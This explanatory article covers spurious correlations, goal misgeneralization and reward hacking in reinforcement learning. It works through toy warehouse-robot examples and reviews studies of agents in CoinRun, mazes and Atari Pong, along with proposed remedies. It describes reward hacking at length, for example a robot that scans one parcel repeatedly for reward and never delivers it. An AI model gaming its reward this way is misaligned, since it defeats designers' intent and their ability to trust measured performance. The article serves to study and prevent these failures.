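# Spurious correlations in reinforcement learning, robust training and reward hacking

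## Spurious features, proxy rewards and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Researchers use it to train robot controllers, the language models behind chatbots, and programs that play video games.

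A spurious correlation is a statistical link between two things, neither of which causes the other. Training environments contain many such links, and an agent can learn to rely on a feature that merely happened to accompany reward in training. It then fails in use when the feature no longer accompanies reward. Robust training includes various methods for maintaining performance when conditions change. Reward hacking is a related failure in which the agent collects plenty of reward, but the reward was a poor measure of what its designers wanted. The two failures can look the same to an observer who sees only a robot doing the wrong thing.

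### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment. For a warehouse robot, the state includes where the robot is, what it is carrying and what its camera shows. The agent picks an action, such as rolling forward or putting a parcel down. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

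The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which in its simplest form has five parts, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real agents often see only part of the state, such as one camera view of a building, and a more general version of the model allows for this.

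The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ at the start, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by reaching the reward sooner. Chance affects the starting state and the steps that follow, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The policy's average return over all runs is its expected return, $J(\pi)$, and standard training searches for the policy that maximizes it.

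A policy's expected return also depends on the environment, including how often each starting situation occurs and where actions lead. A policy with the best expected return in the training environment may therefore have a poor one elsewhere. Expected return also depends on the reward function $R$, which somebody had to write or have a program learn. If $R$ measures the wrong thing, the policy that scores best on it can be a bad one even in the training environment.

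### Correlation through a common cause

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses a driving example to show how a spurious correlation can arise. A self-driving car that trains on ordinary roads meets heavy traffic when the scene is bright and light traffic when it is dark. Neither causes the other; both depend on the time of day, which affects daylight and how many people are travelling. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and often the agent cannot observe it. The correlation disappears when the confounder is held fixed. For example, floodlighting a road at two in the morning makes it brighter but does not add traffic.

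A policy trained on such roads can treat darkness as a sign that the road is empty. This does no harm while the pattern holds, but when a concert ends at midnight, the road is both dark and full, a combination absent from the training data. Brightness is a spurious feature here because it is correlated with another feature, or with reward, in the training data without causing it.

Confounders are only one source of these links. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem across machine learning, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Its running example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, so the background is informative in any representative sample. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them,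 the signature would be just as informative, but only in that dataset.

The survey also notes that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task is to sort pictures by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird is the spurious one. Spurious features therefore cannot be identified from the data alone, even from the strength of a correlation, since a spurious correlation may be perfect.

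### The blue shelf

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it takes to the marked shelf, and 0 otherwise. Each run has one parcel, one marked shelf and one blue shelf. Rewards are not discounted, so the score is the number of correct deliveries. The engineers train the robot on 1,000 runs in a single building, and the marked shelf is blue in every run. The building's floor plan is a confounder because it determined both which shelf was painted blue and which was marked.

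The policies "go to the marked shelf" and "go to the blue shelf" both score 1,000, because they produce the same movements on these runs. The engineers intended the first, but the reward does not favor it over the second, and a million more runs in the same building would not change that.

When two features predict equally well, training of this general kind tends to settle on the one that is easier to learn, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Here that is probably colour, since blue paint covers a whole shelf and is visible from across the hall, while the mark may be a label the size of a hand. Noise can have the same effect. If glare sometimes hides the label from the camera, colour is the better predictor even inside the training building.

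The robot then moves to other warehouses. In 1,000 new runs, the marked shelf is blue in 250 and a different shelf is blue in the other 750. The rule "go to the marked shelf" still scores 1,000, but "go to the blue shelf" scores 250. More generally, if the marked shelf is blue in a fraction $p$ of runs, the expected return per run is 1 for the first rule and $p$ for the second. These returns are equal only when $p = 1$, as it was in training.

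The change from $p = 1$ to $p = 0.25$ is a distribution shift, a change between training and use in which situations occur or how often. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses such shifts to distinguish core features from spurious ones. Under its definition, the mark is a core feature because the correct shelf carries it with probability 1 both before and after the move. Colour is a spurious feature because the probability that the correct shelf is blue falls from 1 to 0.25. The policy already had its fault when training ended, but the robot's 1,000 perfect scores did not reveal it.

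The robot still steers around obstacles, carries the parcel safely and arrives at a shelf, but in 750 cases the shelf is the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this kind of failure. In one of its experiments, an agent trained to fetch a coin in a video game ran past the coin to the end of the level. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward after a distribution shift because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. A robot that spun on the spot in the new building would also earn low reward, but that would not be goal misgeneralization because its skills would have failed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the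 task after a little extra tuning.

"Going to the blue shelf" is the robot's proxy goal. A proxy goal is one that the agent behaves as if it pursued, and that fits the true reward in training but not elsewhere. The true reward is the score that captures what the designers want, here the number of parcels on marked shelves. As Shah and colleagues define it, a goal is a task that the agent's behaviour can be viewed as solving well. The agent need not have an inner representation of the task or a desire to carry it out.

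### The scanner

Now suppose the building stays the same but the reward changes, because the engineers have no easy way to check where a parcel ends up. An older robot in the same warehouse carries each parcel to the marked shelf and scans it once on arrival, which makes the scanner beep. The engineers therefore give the new robot a reward of 1 for every beep. This seems reasonable from the older robot's behavior, since each beep comes with a delivery.

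Each run lasts 100 steps. Carrying the parcel to the shelf and scanning it takes 20 steps and earns one beep. Scanning alone takes one step, and the robot can scan the same parcel repeatedly. A robot that stands still and scans for the whole run earns 100 beeps. One that delivers the parcel first and then scans it for the remaining 80 steps earns only 81, so delivering the parcel lowers the reward. Training therefore produces a robot that only scans. Over 1,000 runs, it collects a reward of 100,000 and delivers no parcels.

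The agent trains on the count of beeps, which is a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute for the true reward. Designers use proxies because what they want is often hard to measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

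A proxy may leave things out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

They illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen never reverses the true ranking, though it sometimes scores two options equally when their true rewards differ. A proxy that rewards only the attic does reverse the ranking. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on this proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and 2. The beep reward fails the same test, with delivery as $\pi$ and repeated scanning as $\pi'$.

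This test shows whether hacking is possible. Judging whether a trained agent has done "badly" also requires a threshold, and the judgment depends on which one is used. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the agent with a reference policy, a known and acceptable way of behaving under which proxy and true reward are correlated. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. The older robot could serve as the reference here, and the new one makes 1,000 fewer deliveries. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is concerned with outright harm, and it separates benefit from detriment by comparing the outcome with that of deploying no agent at all. By that standard the scanning robot is useless but not harmful, provided that nobody else needed the parcel.

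### Proxy goal and proxy reward

| Policy | Runs | Score on the training reward | Parcels on the marked shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the blue shelf | 1,000 in training | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Go to the blue shelf | 1,000 after the shift | 250 | 250 |
| Scan one parcel over and over | 1,000 in training | 100,000 | 0 |

The first robot scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, while the second scores well. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction between an agent whose goal has misgeneralized and one that exploits a misspecified reward. Engineers can therefore check a misbehaving robot by computing its score on the training reward. A low score points to goal misgeneralization and a high one to reward hacking.

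Much of the literature uses "proxy" for both proxy goals and proxy rewards, which can be confusing. A proxy reward is part of the training set-up. Somebody wrote it or trained a model to produce it, and engineers can inspect it before the agent starts training. A proxy goal describes what the agent learned, and it can arise even when the reward is correct in every run. Nobody chose "go to the blue shelf" or wrote it in the code, so engineers can only infer it, most easily by watching the robot in a building where the blue shelf is not the marked shelf.

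The two robots need different remedies. The obvious step for the first is to train it in buildings where colour and mark disagree, but the reward has to be correct in those buildings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states this as an assumption of its approach and notes that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. Training in more buildings would not help the second robot, because scanning the same parcel again produces a beep in any building. Its engineers could count distinct parcels on the marked shelf instead, or fit a scanner that ignores repeats. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction between two overlapping kinds of reward hacking, those due to flawed rewards and those due to loosely constrained environments, and says the boundary is fuzzy. The second robot's behaviour could fit either kind, since changing the reward or the scanner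 would remove the incentive to scan the same parcel again.

Some papers do not distinguish between the two failures. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for example, treats goal misgeneralization as another name for the behaviour behind reward hacking.

### What "robust" means

A policy is robust if it performs well over a stated range of environments or rewards, called the uncertainty set. The set may cover where actions lead, what they earn, or both. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) covers both, with separate limits on how far the transition probabilities and the rewards may stray from their assumed values. Policies are commonly judged by their worst case in the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), for example, describes robust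 methods as choosing a policy that does well against the least favourable model. In the warehouse, suppose the range is every value of $p$ from 0 to 1. Over 1,000 runs, the worst score of "go to the marked shelf" is 1,000 and the worst score of "go to the blue shelf" is 0, so this standard separates two policies that ordinary training could not. If the robot with the scanner is still rewarded for beeps, repeated scanning scores 100,000 at every value of $p$. It is therefore perfectly robust over these environments, even though it delivers no parcels. Its worst-case score would fall only if the range also included other rewards, such as one for parcels on the marked shelf.

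## The CoinRun agent that went right instead of to the coin

Langosco and colleagues published the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in 2022. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they need.

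The researchers trained a neural network for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the screen image as its only input. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. As with the marked shelf and the blue shelf, "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training.

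### Capability failure and goal failure

An agent can also miss coins because it plays badly, so Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level. They counted these on the kind of level the agent had trained on. In a goal failure, the agent reached the end but missed the coin, and they counted these on levels with randomly placed coins.

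The number of coins collected is weak evidence that an agent is seeking them, because an agent that heads right hits many by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a script that only moved and jumped to the right reached the coin in 55.50% of levels, compared with 59.13% for an agent with standard training. They think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided hazards. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and then made the coin invisible. The agent's score barely changed, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by chance. In Langosco and colleagues' own comparison, however, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour somewhat.

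They also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Goal failures fell sharply when just 2% of levels had one, and more randomization helped further. These are distinguishing levels, training environments in which pursuing the proxy goal reduces true reward. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of the level misses 10 points, so training can favour "go to the coin".

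These levels need not cover everything the agent will meet later. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in two other games. In one, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, which they gradually widened. To their mild surprise, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is likely because a mouse heading for the corner loses little when the cheese is only a few squares away from it.

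In a second version of the maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so location was no longer a clue. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. The training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape, so the preference for colour came from the network's own tendencies.

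The other game has keys and chests. Each key opens one chest and is then used up, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so the agent needed only half the keys, but it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Collecting keys was never rewarded in itself, so an agent can learn a proxy goal from what was only a useful step towards reward.

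### The actor and the critic

The agents in these games learned by proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that trains two components together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow from the current state. Training shifts the actor towards actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. In CoinRun, the actor's behaviour did not match the critic's estimates of what was valuable, even though they were trained together.

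Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned a proxy too. To find out whether the actor had learned the same one, the researchers made the end wall passable. The critic's prediction peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, or turned back after going through. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

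The critic's proxy was thus "be at the wall", while the actor's was "move right". Both led to the same behaviour in training because the wall stopped the agent. Even a correct critic would therefore not guarantee a correct policy, since the actor can still learn something simpler than what the critic rewards. Engineers who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the passable wall.

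### When the failure can arise

Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations. Otherwise the agent tends to memorize sequences of actions and fails after a distribution shift. Second, some proxy must correlate with the true reward in training but not after the shift. The correlation in training follows from the agent's good score there, because pursuing whatever goal its behaviour fits must have earned plenty of true reward.

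These conditions are not sufficient, because an agent could also have learned to fetch the coin under them. The outcome depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to learn some rules more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or gives the agent something to achieve more often. For example, an agent collects keys earlier and more often than it opens chests.

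Both conditions are easy to meet, since most practical tasks need varied training and most complex environments contain proxies. The conditions are therefore of little use for identifying which tasks are dangerous. But they explain why training on 100,000 different levels did not prevent the failure in CoinRun. The terrain varied between levels, which taught the agent to run and jump, but the coin was always in the same position.

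### Agents and devices

The definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent "appears" to pursue some other goal. To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues use a framework by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that compares two explanations of a behaviour. The behaviour may come from an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, or from a device, which follows a fixed rule from observations to actions without aiming at anything.

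The procedure starts with a record $\tau$ of what the policy did in one run. The researchers list the goals an agent might have, each written as a reward function $R$, and give each a prior weight $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. They then calculate how probable the record would be if the agent were pursuing each goal, and add up the weighted results:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

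A second sum runs over the possible devices $d$:

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its runs there. Bayes' rule then shows which of the listed goals best explains the behaviour.

They tried this on a 20 by 20 grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. They used a script to generate four kinds of path instead of training agents. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means the explanation makes the path more probable.

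| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified each path correctly. It classifies a path to the old place as goal-directed, and because that path gets low reward, it is a case of goal misgeneralization. The wandering path also gets low reward, but the method classifies it as the behavior of a device, so it is a capability failure.

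The calculation is feasible here because there are only a few hundred possible goals and a device receives very little input. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that sensible prior weights for goals are generally hard to choose. Systems of several interacting agents also do not fit the division well. For CoinRun itself, the evidence that the agent's proxy goal was "move right" comes from behavioural tests such as the passable wall.

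### A definition without reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues' definition avoids calculating these probabilities. It applies to any learned function from inputs to outputs, so it does not need a reward or even an environment. In one example, which involved no reinforcement learning, they gave a large language model ten worked problems that each required asking for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. Its behaviour fitted the goal "ask at least one question, then answer".

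Another of their examples does involve reinforcement learning, and comes from an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from run to run. It gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it receives its past rewards as input. In training, the world sometimes contained a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

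Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, collecting repeated penalties and scoring far lower than a random policy. The penalties were among its inputs, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot and search for the right order. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and it did much less damage to the agent's score because standing still loses almost no reward.

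Shah and colleagues caution that they and others designed many of the known examples to produce the failure. The examples therefore prove that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### Asking an expert for help

Adding training levels with the coin elsewhere works in CoinRun, but someone has to realize beforehand that the coin's position matters. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried a remedy that does not depend on this foresight. Their agent trained only with the coin on the right, but when it appeared uncertain in the test levels, it could hand the next move to an expert, a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins.

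They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions. With one of these measures, the agent asked for help when its most probable action was less probable than it had usually been in training. All five gave better results than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely. However, the agent mostly asked after it had missed the coin and reached the far wall without the level ending. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level.

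The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those in training. It worked better, especially when it examined the agent's internal representation of the screen instead of the raw image. But it only roughly matched an agent that asked for help at random moments, which clearly beat all five measures of uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests do well because many come early, while the expert can still steer the agent to the coin.

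To see how much better-timed requests for help could improve performance, they trained two more policies on the test levels. At each step, these policies chose only whether the agent or the expert acted. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert alone. The policy that received the raw screen chose the expert 11.4% of the time when there was a coin and never when there wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal representation chose the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, and tended to do so near ledges.

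Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably does not include the coin. If so, the agent could not use any measure based on that representation to detect that the coin had moved. Their evidence is indirect. A policy may ignore information it has, and asking for help near ledges already worked well because many coins lay on them. Langosco and colleagues, using a different method, found that the coin's pixels did occasionally affect their critic's predictions.

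*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments and penalized the agent for each step of help. Asking for help at random was again among the stronger methods, and no method came first in more than three environments. The paper's version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels but not the position of the coin, so it tests whether help makes up for missing skill. It doesn't test whether the newer methods would detect that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

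### Feedback from a language model

A language model can supply some of the knowledge the agent lacks, such as that the goal of the maze is the cheese rather than the corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this on the cheese maze, not on CoinRun. They paused the agent's training and showed examples of its behaviour to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of their queries, the model identified that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.

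They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare pairs of runs. They used its answers to train a reward model, a network that learns to predict reward from such judgements. The agent finished training in its original mazes, using the reward model's output. It never trained in the new mazes, but the reward model penalized habits that had led it away from the cheese there.

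The researchers tried this with different sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. The method improved performance on random mazes for seven of the sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. It made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, because a penalty for going to the corner is of little use when the agent has to go there to get the cheese. With large regions there was less to gain, because ordinary training already taught the agent to look for the cheese. GPT-4 Turbo was a weak judge by current standards, correctly telling whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. A better model might give a more accurate reward, but it would still face the same difficulty at size 1.

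### Learning both rules and choosing between them

When two features are perfectly correlated in training, an algorithm can also learn a separate rule for each and decide between them later. The company Aligned AI developed a method that does this, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), and Armstrong and colleagues applied it to CoinRun. Their agent first trained with the coin on the right, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward there. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin.

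An agent trained on the average of the two candidate rewards reached the coin in 65.42% of test levels. In another version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the correct reward. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new kind of level using that reward, and reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. They did not compare it with an agent trained on real rewards for randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many misses came from an imperfect reward and how many from ordinary deaths and dead ends.

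The version of ACE used on CoinRun was proprietary. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, later described how a version for image and text classifiers works. Two classifiers learn from the same labelled examples, and both have to get them right. They also receive new examples without labels, on some of which the correlated features disagree. For each new example $x$, the algorithm calculates the probability that the first classifier answers 1 and the second answers 0:

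$$p_1(1 \mid x)\; p_2(0 \mid x).$$

It picks the examples with the highest values and trains the classifiers to give opposite answers on them more confidently. It then does the same with 0 and 1 swapped, and leaves the remaining new examples alone.

Suppose the classifiers judge whether a CoinRun image deserves a reward. For an image of the agent at the right-hand wall with no coin nearby, the first gives a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, so the value is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36. For an image with both the wall and the coin, each gives 0.95, so the value is 0.95 × (1 − 0.95), or about 0.05. Training therefore pushes the two classifiers to disagree on the image without the coin. One moves towards judging by the wall and the other towards judging by the coin, though they can still agree on the image that has both.

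Earlier methods pushed the classifiers to disagree as much as possible, or to be statistically independent, which works well only if the features are related in that way in the new data. ACE instead needs a minimum rate of disagreement. In tests on six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the features disagreed on 10% of new examples. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when they disagreed on at least half, but poorly when they disagreed on fewer. Daniels and colleagues list this sensitivity to the chosen minimum as one of two basic limitations. The other is that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the sky, and still fit all the labelled examples. Choosing between the classifiers also requires a few correct labels from the new setting.

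The CoinRun failure is therefore easy to fix when engineers can include some training levels with the coin elsewhere and reward the agent correctly in them. Regret-based training, which Langosco and colleagues did not use, can seek out such levels automatically. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that other assumptions may be necessary when no such levels are available before deployment, and refers to the work on asking for help. Methods that don't rely on correct rewards in such levels have made only partial progress, and each needs a substitute, such as an expert on call or unlabelled images from the new levels.

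## Atari agents that fail on easier versions of their games

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a side scores when the other misses. Pong is one of a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning. The agent controls the right paddle and the game's own program controls the left. The reward is the score, which is what the designers care about, and well-trained agents usually win easily.

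Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that such agents used the opponent's paddle to position their own. The game's program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height follows the ball's with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 0.996. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even be a more reliable cue than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen.

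The researchers noticed this because they had built SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen and calculates quantities such as the distance between two of them. It then chooses its action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those quantities. The tree for Pong tested the difference in height between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, both the SCoBots and ordinary agents, which learn from the screen image with a neural network, fell to the level of random play.

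Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. For Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch. But a saliency map shows only that an object matters, not how the network uses it. An agent that infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle could produce the same map as one that tracks the ball and uses the paddle's position to aim its shots.

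### The lazy enemy

An agent might also fail when the paddle is invisible because the screen looks unfamiliar. The "lazy enemy" variation avoids this problem by keeping every object visible. The software described in *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates this variation by changing the game's memory while it runs, since the source code is not public. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in memory cells 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

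At each step, the software compares the ball's current and previous positions. If the ball is heading for the agent, the software resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which it last hit the ball. The paddle therefore stands still until the agent returns the ball, then moves normally again. The ball's flight does not change, so the modification does not make the game harder for a player who follows the ball.

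Pong is played to 21 points, and the agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's. An agent trained on the original game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the CoinRun agent, scored 16.0 on that game and −12.6 against the lazy enemy. A second PPO agent, trained against the lazy enemy from the start, scored 18.1 against it. The variation is therefore no harder to learn, and the first agent's drop came from what it had learned on the original game.

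Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with more algorithms. They measured the change in performance after subtracting the score of random play, $R$, from the player's score, $M$:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}.$$

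Random play scores −20.6 on both versions of Pong. PPO therefore beat random play by 38.6 points on the original but by only 5.6 points against the lazy enemy, losing 85% of its advantage. The table applies the formula to some of the study's Pong scores. The DQN algorithm learns to predict the return of each action, and the IMPALA algorithm collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

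| Player | Original | Lazy enemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People with little practice | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

IMPALA hardly suffered, although it was also much weaker on the original game. The shortcut is therefore common but not inevitable.

### Why the tests were easier

HackAtari had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games by the time of the 2025 study. Blüml and colleagues tested six deep reinforcement learning algorithms on about 30 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. For one algorithm, no agent was available on some games.

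Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on harder variations. Even an agent that understands a game perfectly may lose points when the game gets harder, so a drop in score on those tests is ambiguous. Blüml and colleagues therefore mainly chose simplifications, which should leave people's scores the same or better. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting ice floes, they lined up the floes and held them still. Other changes affected only colours.

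To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person played one game, practising for 10 to 15 minutes before playing the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The paper reports 128 participants in some places and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people finished, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble, which left eight or nine people per game.

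People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. Even the most robust of the deep agents, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse. In Freeway with stopped cars, people's scores rose from about 18 crossings to 36, while DQN's fell from 27 to zero. IMPALA's rose slightly, from 33 to 35. Despite its large losses on many games, IMPALA's average over all the variations remained above that of expert human players on the original games.

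### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

An agent that receives a list of objects, as a SCoBot does, cannot be misled by background pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested several such object-centred agents on the same 15 variations. Changes of colour hardly affected them. SCoBots did best, and their performance dropped by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-centred agents performed much worse under most changes to gameplay.

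Giving a Pong agent a list of objects does not stop it from relying on the opponent's paddle, because the paddle is on the list and its height is as good a cue there as on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues solved this by deleting the opponent from the SCoBots' list before training. The new agents played well whether or not the paddle was visible, and they learned to win with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching. An extra reward for keeping the agent's paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent. Both remedies require a person who already knows which object is misleading. Here, the researchers could identify it by reading the decision tree.

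### From a lower score to a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude from the performance drops that agents consistently learn shortcuts. The evidence is strong for Pong, because the decision tree, the frozen paddle, the retrained agent and the deleted object all indicate the same cause. For most of the other games, the only evidence is the drop, which can have other causes.

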